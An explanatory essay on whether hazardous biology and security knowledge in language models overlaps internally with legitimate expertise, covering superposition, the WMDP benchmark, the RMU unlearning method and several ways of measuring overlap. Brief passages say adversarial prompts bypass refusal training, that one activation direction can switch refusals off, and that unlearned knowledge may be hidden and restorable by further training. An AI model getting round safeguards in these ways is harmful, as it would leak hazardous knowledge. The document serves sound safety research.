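# How far hazardous knowledge in language models shares internal representations with legitimate biology and security expertise

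## The question, and the background needed to follow it

Large language models learn from web text, including textbooks, research papers and source code, and acquire considerable specialist knowledge of biology and computer security. Much of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A scientist who models vaccine candidates against a virus and a person who wants the virus to spread more easily start from the same virology. An engineer checking that a patch has fixed a flaw in a program and an attacker trying to exploit that flaw both have to understand it. Ronchetti's *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) opens with both examples and proposes a way to delete the harmful half of such pairs while leaving the other half intact.

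Whether a developer can remove hazardous knowledge from a language model without damaging neighbouring expertise depends on how the model stores them. Hazardous knowledge here means knowledge that would materially help someone cause serious harm. Neighbouring expertise means the legitimate knowledge closest to it in subject, such as general virology or defensive security. A developer could in principle remove one and keep the other if they rely on different internal representations, but if they rely on the same ones, an edit that destroys the hazardous knowledge will also damage the expertise. Researchers call the degree of sharing overlap, or entanglement, and they disagree about how much there is.

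### Activations, features and superposition

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

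$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention update. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small network that works on each token separately, transforms the vector and often supplies facts. The vector at a given layer is the model's activation there. Activations change with every text, whereas the weights, the numbers that fix what each layer computes, stay put once training ends. So "overlap" can refer to two texts that produce similar activations, or to two bodies of knowledge that depend on the same weights, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

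A single number in an activation (a "neuron") rarely has one clear meaning, since many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that tend to be active when a particular concept is present. They measure how strongly a feature is present by projecting the activation onto its direction. Barez and colleagues count a direction as a feature only if pushing the activation along it also changes the model's behaviour in a way that matches the concept. They add that some concepts do not correspond to straight directions, so it is best to treat this account as an approximation that often works.

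The main theoretical reason to expect shared representations is superposition, in which a network represents many more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, and a model probably has use for far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, so a network can represent the extra features if it tolerates slight overlaps between them.

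They showed this in networks small enough to draw. One network had to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important features its own axis and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

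The price is interference. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and a direction $w_i$ of length one, the activation is the sum $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, and projecting it onto the direction of feature $j$ gives

$$w_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The second term is the combined contribution of every other active feature whose direction is not at right angles to $w_j$. In a regular pentagon, a feature active at strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on the two directions next to it and about −0.81 on the two beyond. The network can filter out these contributions with a function that sets negative values to zero and a threshold that removes small positive ones. This works as long as features seldom fire together, because two adjacent features that are active at once inflate each other's readings. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition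 in Neural Networks*, that the filtering also shrinks the values that should be kept.

This argument alone predicts a little overlap between any two subjects, even cookery and virology. It doesn't explain why vaccine design and pathogen enhancement should overlap *more* than other pairs. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) offers a reason to expect this. It studied superposition with features that tend to occur together, as they do in real text. When two features usually appear in the same passage, interference between them can help, because a bit of one leaking into the other is often correct. The networks in that study arranged features by how they occur together and formed clusters of related meaning. The setting was deliberately simple, but the result fits the worry about dual-use subjects well, since papers on vaccines and papers on transmissibility share so much vocabulary.

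Ronchetti gives shared vocabulary as a separate reason to expect overlap, and adds that the early and middle layers build general concepts, while legitimate and harmful tasks diverge mostly in the later layers. These are premises of the method and rest largely on earlier work. Ronchetti also describes paired tasks as lying at a "boundary", which refers to how the prompts were written, not to a measured distance between activations. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, because neurons that respond to several concepts can arise even when a network has more dimensions than it needs. The theory suggests overlap but doesn't predict how much.

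### Removing knowledge and declining to use it

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers call the texts whose knowledge they want to remove the forget set, and the texts whose knowledge they want to keep the retain set. The adjacent set is the part of the retain set closest in subject to the forget set, and most of the difficulty is in preserving the knowledge it covers. For example, when a model loses its knowledge of bioweapons, keeping its ability to answer questions about ordinary viruses is harder than keeping its ability to answer questions about history. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that deleting everything a model knows about high school chemistry, just to prevent it from producing dangerous information, is likely to be overbroad.

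Refusal training, by contrast, teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in the weights. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, described it as the main safeguard of the time but preferred removal because adversarial prompts can bypass refusal. When that happens, the model can still give a useful answer, which it could not do if the knowledge had been removed.

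Researchers do not always keep to this distinction when they use the word "unlearning". *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) defines it as the ability to selectively forget *or suppress* knowledge, and suppression can leave the knowledge intact inside the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes true removal from concealment in the model's outputs and argues that current tests cannot certify removal. Part of the difficulty is that a wrong answer is consistent with both. Li and colleagues tried to tell them apart by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to pick the right answer from the model's activations, because knowledge that a model merely withholds might still be detectable there. Other researchers prefer to combine the two interventions, as in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), whose subtitle refers to unifying "knowledge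 erasure and refusal".

Steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by adding, removing or clamping directions in the activations while the model runs. It matters to the distinction between removal and refusal because it can change whether a model refuses. Barez and colleagues describe earlier work that found a single direction which moves a model towards or away from refusing, but they warn that this may not be the only way the model represents refusal. Even so, if someone can switch off a model's refusals along one direction, the model already had the knowledge needed to answer.

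### WMDP, the standard test

Most experiments on removing hazardous knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, so random guessing scores about 25%. The questions cover biology (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408). Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000.

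A public list of questions about how to build a weapon would itself help people build one, so the writers asked instead about knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous details, closely related to them, or a component of them. They first worked out threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would go through. For biology, these run from choosing an agent through designing, building and testing it, and for security, from reconnaissance to what happens after a break-in. Among components with both offensive and defensive uses, the writers favoured the mainly offensive ones, because they did not want people to use the benchmark to remove defensive knowledge from models. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts look at every biology and chemistry question, and took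 legal advice on export controls.

WMDP therefore measures hazardous knowledge only by proxy. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three bands: general knowledge to keep, expert material, and the hazard itself. WMDP tests the middle band. One of its biology categories is dual-use virology, and another covers research on viral vectors, which Li and colleagues say has significant benefits for gene therapy. If an experiment finds overlap between WMDP and ordinary biology, the finding applies to this middle band, and the most dangerous details may behave differently. The team has one piece of evidence that they behave alike. It held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and a model's accuracy on those was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports using WMDP as a proxy for what a model can answer, but it isn't evidence about internal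 representations.

The benchmark comes with texts for training. The biology forget set consists of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, including those from which the experts drew their questions. For the security forget set, the team searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for practical detail on offensive methods. They kept the passages that scored 9 or more. The retain sets come from the same sources. For biology, the team sampled papers from across the subject and removed any that matched keywords from the hazardous topics. For security, they searched for subjects such as databases, operating systems and web development.

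These subject-specific retain sets are the closest thing WMDP has to an adjacent set, but they fit that role only loosely. The keyword screen removes the legitimate virology most likely to overlap with the forget set, and the security search terms cover general computing but not defensive security. The forget texts also don't fully cover the test questions. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any fairly long keyword from each correct answer appears anywhere in the matching forget set. One did for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of security questions, and many of the matches were coincidences of wording. A method that removes exactly the knowledge in the security forget texts could therefore leave a model able to answer many of the security questions.

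### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published the benchmark along with an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text and holds them steady on harmless text.

1. Copy the model. One copy stays frozen as a reference and the other gets updated. Pick a fairly early layer $\ell$ (the seventh in the smallest model they tried).
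2. Draw a random direction $u$ of length one, and keep it fixed throughout.
3. Run a forget passage through the updated copy. For each token $t$, take the activation at layer $\ell$ and compute its squared distance from $c \cdot u$, where $c$ sets how long the target vector is. The average is the forget loss:
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \text{average of } \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2.$$
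4. Run a retain passage through both copies and compute how far the updated activations have drifted from the frozen ones:
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \text{average of } \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2.$$
5. Adjust the weights to reduce $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ says how much the retained text counts. Only the MLP weights in layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$ change.
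6. Repeat for a few hundred batches, alternating between biology and security.

The target can be random because its direction hardly matters. The team found this after trying an earlier version of the method, which pushed activations towards a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding of the subject. The method works by making the activations so large that the later layers can no longer use them.

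On Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the security questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the drops were much larger in introductory virology and computer security. Results were similar on two larger models. The team did not try RMU on chemistry because it was unsure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

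Overlap matters because it can bring the two losses into conflict. If a forget passage and a retain passage reach the edited layers with the same activations, the weights must give both the same output, so they cannot move one to $c \cdot u$ and leave the other unchanged. With partial overlap, the method has to compromise. RMU's training largely avoided this conflict because Li and colleagues left out their own subject-specific retain sets. They found that RMU worked better with a retain set quite unlike the forget set, which they attributed to the model relearning from similar texts what it had just lost, so they used passages from Wikipedia. With that retain set, hardly anything in the retain loss protects virology. They acknowledge that RMU therefore cannot determine exactly what to unlearn and what to keep, so some of its damage to neighbouring subjects could come from the choice of texts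 and not from overlap in the model.

It is also unclear whether RMU removes knowledge or conceals it. Its inventors concede that, because it edits only three layers, it may obscure knowledge more than erase it. They also found that further training could restore the lost performance.

The WMDP benchmark and the RMU unlearning method both date from 2024 and remain in regular use. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) used RMU as one of three methods because earlier comparisons had found that it balances forgetting and general performance well. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still tests on WMDP with the same Zephyr-7B model. Ronchetti treats RMU as a standard method and reports WMDP scores for newer models of three to four billion parameters. Much of the evidence on overlap therefore comes from models far smaller than the ones people worry about.

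### Four views

Some researchers hold that hazardous knowledge and neighbouring expertise are one body of knowledge inside the model. Ronchetti calls their entanglement an intrinsic geometric property of the representations. Others hold that the right tools can find separate features for the dangerous part. They cite work such as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet for security vulnerabilities in code and for dangerous content such as making bioweapons. The paper also warns against reading much into the mere existence of these features. A third group argues that a model's tendency to give harmful answers can be isolated and changed, but that the knowledge behind those answers cannot be separated from legitimate knowledge. A fourth view is that the amount of sharing is not fixed and depends on how the developer trains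 the model.

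## How overlap is measured

These views disagree partly about how much overlap there is, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Some compare the activations that two sets of text produce. Others compare gradients, which describe how changing the weights would affect the model's performance on each set. Others look for weights or features that the model uses for both subjects. Still others send the model requests and record which ones it answers. Each approach defines "overlap" differently, so two papers that both report a lot of it may have found different things.

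### Distance between clouds of activations

Recording a model's activation at one layer for each text in a set gives a cloud of points, one per text. The simplest measures count two subjects as overlapping if the clouds for their texts lie on top of each other. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues proposed such a score in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) and tried it on image classifiers. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt applied it to language models in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), calling it the Variance Entanglement Score (VES).

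Write $\phi_i$ for the activation of example $i$, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ for the average activations of the retain set $R$ and the forget set $S$, and $\mu$ for the average over both sets together. Then

$$\text{VES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \lVert\phi_i - \mu_R\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \lVert\phi_j - \mu_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_R - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_S - \mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

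The top is the spread within the two sets and the bottom is the separation between them, so a higher score means more overlap.

Suppose each activation is a single number, with retain points at 1 and 3 and forget points at 5 and 7. The set averages are 2 and 6, and the overall average is 4. Each point lies 1 from its own set's average, so each set's variance is 1 and the numerator is 1 + 1 = 2. Both set averages lie 2 from the overall average, so the denominator is ½(2² + 2²) = 4, and the score is 2/4 = 0.5. If the forget points are at 2 and 4 instead, the numerator is still 2, but the set averages are 2 and 3, each 0.5 from the overall average. The denominator falls to 0.25 and the score rises to 8.

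Scores on real data can be far higher. Zhao and colleagues sorted training images by their distance from the overall average and took slices of 3,000 to make forget sets with low, medium and high overlap. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the three scores were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Even in the "low" case, the spread within the sets was hundreds of times the separation between them. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the "low" score was about 964. No particular score marks the point where two sets become entangled, so the score is only useful for comparisons within one setup.

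The score also depends on how many examples come from each set. If the forget set makes up a share $p$ of the examples and the two averages are a distance $d$ apart, the score's denominator is $\frac{1}{2}(p^2 + (1-p)^2)\,d^2$. This equals $d^2/4$ for sets of equal size and approaches $d^2/2$ as the forget set's share shrinks. The score for the same two clouds can therefore vary by up to a factor of two.

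A more serious weakness is that the separation depends only on the averages. If the retain points are at 1 and 7 and the forget points are at 3 and 5, both averages are 4, so the denominator is zero and the score is infinite. Yet the two sets are easy to tell apart, because both forget points lie between the retain points.

Wybitul and colleagues used two further measures that can pick up differences of this sort. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel $k$, a similarity score that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The usual choice is Gaussian, $k(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within one set, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average across them:

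$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(r,r')} + \overline{k(s,s')} - 2\,\overline{k(r,s)}.$$

The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. For one-dimensional clouds of equal size, this is easy to calculate by sorting the points in each cloud, pairing them in order, and averaging the squared gaps. In thousands of dimensions the full distance is hard to estimate reliably, so researchers project both clouds onto many random directions, do the one-dimensional calculation on each, and average the results. Wybitul and colleagues used 512 directions, and combined five kernel widths for MMD.

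Here are all three measures on the toy data, using a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and including each point's similarity to itself. Higher values mean more overlap for VES and less overlap for the other two.

| Retain points | Forget points | VES | MMD² | Squared Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 5, 7 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 16 |
| 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 8 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 1, 7 | 3, 5 | infinite | 0.93 | 4 |

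The measures give the same order for the first two rows but place the third differently. The third row is the most entangled of the three by VES, nearly as separate as the first by MMD, and in between by the Wasserstein distance. It looks so separate by MMD because the kernel is narrow enough to give almost no similarity to points more than a few units apart, whether the gap is moderate or large.

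Doubling every activation leaves VES unchanged but quadruples the squared Wasserstein distance, so Wybitul and colleagues rescaled every activation to length one. They also warn that the three measures use different scales and that their absolute values cannot be compared across pairs of subjects, so they reported only how much each value changed relative to a baseline model. Measured this way, all three gave the same overall picture of six small models trained to differ in overlap.

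These measures are easy to compute, since they need only two sets of text and the model's activations. But they pick up any difference between the sets, including ones unrelated to the knowledge at issue. For example, RMU usually uses research papers as the text to forget and Wikipedia passages as the text to keep. Activations from the two would probably form separate clusters because the texts are written differently, even if the model stored its knowledge of both in the same place.

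### Subspaces and the angles between them

To find which directions two subjects have in common, researchers look for the subspace that holds most of each subject's activations, meaning the small set of directions along which those activations are large. A distance between the subjects doesn't identify the directions they share.

Ronchetti's unlearning method relies on this. Ronchetti runs a set of legitimate queries through a model, collects the activation $h_t$ at each of the $N$ tokens, and forms the second-moment matrix

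$$K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} h_t h_t^{\top}.$$

For any direction $v$ of length one, $v^{\top} K v$ is the average squared projection of the activations onto $v$, or the energy in that direction. The eigenvectors of $K$ are perpendicular directions, ordered from the one with the most energy to the one with the least, and the eigenvalues $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ are the amounts. The size of the subspace is the smallest number of directions that together hold a chosen share $\tau$ of the energy, often 95%:

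$$r(\tau) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_k}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_d} \geq \tau\right\},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Take eigenvalues of 6, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 10. The first direction holds 60% of the energy, the first two hold 80% and the first three hold exactly 95%, so the subspace has three dimensions out of a possible four.

Ronchetti does not subtract the average activation first, because a weight matrix acts on the whole activation, average included. That reason is sound, but keeping the average affects the count. Suppose all the activations shared a large constant component along the first direction, which raised the first eigenvalue from 6 to 96. That direction would then hold 96% of the energy, even though the texts differed from one another as much as before. The count also grows with the number of queries. In Ronchetti's tests it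 rose more than sixfold as the queries went from 10 to 500, so a small subspace may partly reflect a small sample.

The size of the subspace of a legitimate subject's activations shows how many directions remain for edits that leave those activations unchanged, but it does not measure overlap with hazardous knowledge. If the hazardous activations lie mostly within that subspace, edits along the remaining directions will have little effect on them.

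Principal angles compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. If the columns of $V_1$ and $V_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $V_1^{\top} V_2$. For example, a floor and a wall share the line where they meet and are otherwise at right angles, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°. Subspace affinity combines the angles into one number between 0 and 1, usually the average of the squared cosines or its square root. Using the average, the floor and the wall have an affinity of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

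In *Learning What to Forget*, Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, represents toxic and safe online comments. They first fine-tuned the model on comments of this kind. They then centred the activations, scaled them to length one, and compared the leading directions of the two sets, up to fifty at a time. Affinity stayed between 0.27 and 0.55, well below the 0.85 they treat as indicating a shared subspace. With fifty directions, about 18 of the angles were below 30°, about 12 were between 30° and 45°, and about 20 were larger. They attribute the small angles to shared syntax and topics and the large ones to content found in only one set, but this can't be confirmed from the angles alone.

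Whether these figures show a lot of overlap depends on the comparison. Two random subspaces of 50 dimensions in a space of 4,096, the size of this model's activations, would have an average squared cosine of 50/4,096, or about 0.012. The angles that Mohanty and colleagues report for fifty directions imply an average of at least 0.39, over thirty times as much. Toxic and safe comments therefore share far more than chance would produce, but far less than two samples of the same kind of comment should. Chance is a weak baseline, however, because almost any two sets of English text have directions in common. The affinity between two unrelated subjects, or between two halves of the safe comments, would be more informative. Toxicity is also largely about tone, so these figures don't indicate what the same calculation would give for virology.

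### Gradients

Unlearning changes a model's weights, so it makes sense to define overlap by the effects of such a change. The loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts it. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Together, the entries give the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient ascent, the crudest unlearning method, moves the weights along $g_f$, the gradient of the loss on the forget set. If $g_r$ is the gradient of the loss on the retain set, a small weight change $\Delta$ changes the retain loss by about $g_r \cdot \Delta$.

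Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, measure what they call the coupling of the two sets by the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_f\rVert\,\lVert g_r\rVert}.$$

A step of length $\rho$ along the forget gradient changes the retain loss by about $\rho\,\lVert g_r\rVert\cos\theta$, where $g_r$ is the retain gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A small enough step therefore raises the retain loss if the cosine is positive and barely changes it if the cosine is zero.

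In a model with only two weights, let the retain gradient be $g_r = (1, 0)$ and the forget gradient be $g_f = (3, 4)$, so the cosine between them is 3/5 = 0.6. A step of length 0.1 along $g_f$ is (0.06, 0.08), which raises the forget loss by 0.5 and the retain loss by 0.06. A step of the same length at right angles to $g_r$ is (0, 0.1), which raises the forget loss by 0.4 and leaves the retain loss unchanged. In general, avoiding the retain gradient multiplies the speed of forgetting by $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients; here that is 0.8. Moderate coupling therefore slows forgetting only a little if the method avoids the retain gradient, but with near-perfect coupling such a method can hardly forget at all.

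Cai and colleagues found positive coupling in every setting they measured. It was low when an image classifier had to forget a whole class of images, but high when it had to forget a random tenth of its training images, or when a language model had to forget facts about invented authors. Pathogen enhancement and vaccine design might behave like two separate classes or like two random samples from one class, and much of the dispute between the four views is about which of these is true.

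An average over the retain set can hide damage to its members. Suppose two retained texts have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the forget gradient is (0, 1). The average retain gradient is (1, 0), so the cosine is zero. Yet a step along the forget gradient raises the loss on the first text and lowers it on the second. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, avoid this by working with the retain-gradient subspace $T_r$, which contains every combination of the gradients of individual retained texts. They split the forget gradient into a part inside $T_r$ and a part perpendicular to it, and define entanglement as the length of the part inside:

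$$\text{ent}(g_f) = \lVert P_{T_r}\, g_f\rVert,$$

where $P_{T_r}$ projects onto the subspace. In the example just given, the two retain gradients span the whole plane, so all of the forget gradient lies inside and the entanglement is 1. Zhou and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, a change to the weights leaves the loss on every retained text unchanged exactly when it is perpendicular to $T_r$. They measure lengths and angles in the geometry of the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), since common optimisers rescale each weight's gradient. This makes the score specific to the training setup as well as to the model. Because it is a length, it also grows with the size of the forget gradient, even if the angle stays the same.

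The gradient account also explains why deleting one example tends to damage predictions for inputs with similar activations. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows this for linear regression, where the prediction for an input $x$ is $\theta \cdot x$. One step of gradient ascent on a deleted example $x_f$ moves the weights $\theta$ along $x_f$, by an amount proportional to the current error on that example. The prediction for any other input $x$ then shifts in proportion to $x \cdot x_f$, so the damage is greatest for inputs that point the same way as $x_f$ and zero for perpendicular ones.

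Something similar holds inside a language model. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix, its gradient for one token is $\delta h^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For a forget token and a retain token, the dot product of the two gradients is

$$(\delta_f \cdot \delta_r)\,(h_f \cdot h_r).$$

The tokens interfere with each other only if both factors are large. Two passages with nearly identical activations can still have perpendicular gradients if the model would have to change its output in unrelated ways to improve on each. This is one reason a measure from the first two families can disagree with a gradient measure on the same texts.

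The main limitation of these gradient measures is that they hold only for small steps. A step perpendicular to the retain gradient can still change the retain loss through curvature, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Cai and colleagues bound this effect by $\frac{1}{2}M\rho^2$, where $M$ is the greatest curvature along the step and $\rho$ is the step's length, so doubling the step quadruples the possible harm. An unlearning run may take hundreds of steps, and a cosine measured at the first step is weak evidence about the overlap at the last. The retain gradient also shrinks towards zero as a model approaches a perfect fit to the retained text, and the cosine is undefined when the gradient is zero. Nobody computes a gradient for everything a model ought to keep. Zhou and colleagues build the subspace from a small batch of retained text and only for selected weights. Projecting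 onto fewer directions can only shorten the result, so a small batch tends to understate the overlap.

### Sets of important weights

Researchers can also ask which individual weights matter most for each subject and count how many appear on both lists. If $A$ and $B$ are the two lists, their Jaccard overlap is the number of weights on both divided by the number on either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

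Two lists of 100 weights with 25 in common have a Jaccard overlap of 25/175, or about 0.14.

Measuring the overlap between two sets of important weights requires a rule for importance and a cut-off, and the result depends on both. One possible rule is the size of each weight's gradient on the forget set. SalUn, an unlearning method that Mohanty and colleagues tested, uses this rule to decide which weights to change, and in their setup it selected half of the weights open to change. Two random lists that each contain half of a model's weights would have a Jaccard overlap of about one third, compared with about 0.005 for two random lists of 1%. An overlap of 0.3 would therefore be close to chance for lists of half the weights but far above chance for lists of 1%.

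Two subjects can depend on the same weight without sharing knowledge, either because both need grammatical English or because superposition has packed unrelated features into the same neurons. A better test is to delete selected weights and see what the model loses. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) prunes weights and then examines what harmful answers the model can still produce. Some comparisons in the paper include random pruning as a control, which helps to separate the effect of removing particular weights from the effect of removing any weights.

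### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and most of the strengths $a_i$ are zero for any one token. A feature fires on a token when its strength is above zero. To measure overlap, a researcher counts how often each feature fires on the forget set and on the retain set. A feature that fires on 500 of 10,000 forget tokens and 10 of 10,000 retain tokens is 50 times as frequent on the forget set, so it is a candidate for knowledge that belongs only there. One that fires on 500 and 400 is shared.

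Comparing features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has the advantage of producing a list that people can inspect, while the other measures produce a number. Ronchetti names SAEs among the tools that researchers use to check whether unlearning has altered a model's internal workings or merely taught it to refuse. But the result depends heavily on the retain set. A feature for viruses in general will look specific to the hazard if the retain set is Wikipedia text, but shared if it is ordinary virology. The result also depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary, because a larger one may split a broad feature into several narrow ones, some of which then fire on only the hazardous set or only the retain set. The method doesn't measure anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and a feature can fire without affecting the model's output.

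### Answers to paired queries

Behavioural measures make no use of the model's internals. The usual design pairs each harmful query with a legitimate one that is as close to it as possible in subject. Ronchetti uses ConceptGuard, a benchmark of 2,595 such pairs, and scores a model by how much more often it complies with the legitimate query:

$$\Delta_{\text{sep}} = \text{average of } \left[\text{Score}(x_b) - \text{Score}(x_f)\right],$$

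where $x_b$ is the legitimate query, $x_f$ is the harmful one, and the score is 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses. A model that answers all the legitimate queries in ten pairs and three of the harmful ones gets (10 − 3)/10 = 0.7.

Close pairing controls for shared vocabulary better than any of the other measures, and developers care directly about the outcome it measures. But the score is very indirect evidence about overlap, because a model scores zero if it either answers everything or refuses everything. SmolLM3-3B, one of the models Ronchetti tested, scored 0.01 before any unlearning because it complied with almost every query, harmful or not. That low score reflects how its developers trained it to respond, and isn't evidence that its knowledge is more entangled than the knowledge of a model that refuses.

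The rate at which a model answers queries also doesn't measure its competence. Ronchetti's "boundary accuracy" is the share of legitimate queries that a model answers, whether or not the answers are right. After one version of the unlearning method, the model Granite-4.2-3B still answered 99.8% of the legitimate queries, but its score on the general exam MMLU fell from 52.4% to 32.3%, not far above guessing. The same problem affects measurements on harmful queries. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* describes pruned models that kept the form of a harmful answer, with numbered steps and topical vocabulary, but gave vague or evasive content. A scorer that checks only for refusals would count those answers as compliance.

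A different behavioural approach is to carry out the unlearning and see where the damage lands. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, work with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. For each set of texts, they work out the factor $m$ by which unlearning multiplies the perplexity. Their damage ratio divides the logarithm of that factor for an evaluation set $e$ by its logarithm for the forget set $f$:

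$$\rho_{f,e} = \frac{\log m_e}{\log m_f}.$$

If perplexity quadruples on the forget set and doubles on the evaluation set, the ratio is log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. A value near 0 means that the damage was mostly confined to the forget set, and a value near 1 means that it was about equal on both sets. But the ratio also depends on the unlearning method. A crude method can produce a high value even in a model where a more precise method could largely separate the two subjects.

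### Why the measures can disagree

The choice of layer can determine the result. Wybitul and colleagues measured overlap at the last of sixteen layers, although the version of RMU they tested edits layers 5 to 7. If Ronchetti is right that legitimate and harmful tasks share most of their early processing and diverge later, a measurement at the last layer will understate the overlap in the early layers, where the edit is made. Measuring different quantities at the same layer can also give different results. Ronchetti computed subspace sizes from the activations and from the gradients of the loss with respect to those activations. The subspace was smaller in the attention layers when computed from activations, but smaller in the MLPs when computed from gradients. Evidently, the directions in which activations are large are not always those in which small changes most affect the output.

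Averaging over tokens is another source of disagreement. Wybitul and colleagues reduce each 1,024-token passage to one average activation, which hides variation within the passage. Hazardous detail may occupy only a few tokens. If ten of the 1,024 tokens have activations that differ by 20 from those of a harmless text, the average moves by only about 0.2. Ronchetti keeps every token, which preserves such details but gives words like "the" and "of" as much weight as technical terms. Any two English texts will share the directions that those words occupy. Ronchetti considers this an advantage because protecting those directions helps keep the model fluent, but it makes the result harder to interpret as a measure of shared expertise.

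Shared vocabulary and style affect every measure that starts from a set of texts. Su and colleagues tested how well the texts alone could predict the damage from unlearning. They made 100 forget sets from ten Wikipedia topics, unlearned each one, and trained simple regression models to predict the damage ratio for every pair of forget set and evaluation set. The inputs were 80 features of the texts, such as their lengths, their vocabulary, and the distance between their average embeddings in a separate sentence-embedding model. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the best predictor explained about 82% of the variance on topics left out of its training, and about 71% on a further topic held back for the final test. The most useful features compared the forget set with the evaluation set.

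Internal structure is still relevant, since a model learns its representations from text and similar texts should produce similar representations. But when an internal overlap score predicts side effects, the similarity of the texts could be driving both, which weakens a common kind of evidence. Wording can also change an internal score greatly even when the fact stays the same. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), which scores facts by how strongly they connect to other facts, gives an example about Harry Potter in which the score rises from 1.37 to 71.2 as the framing of the prompt changes.

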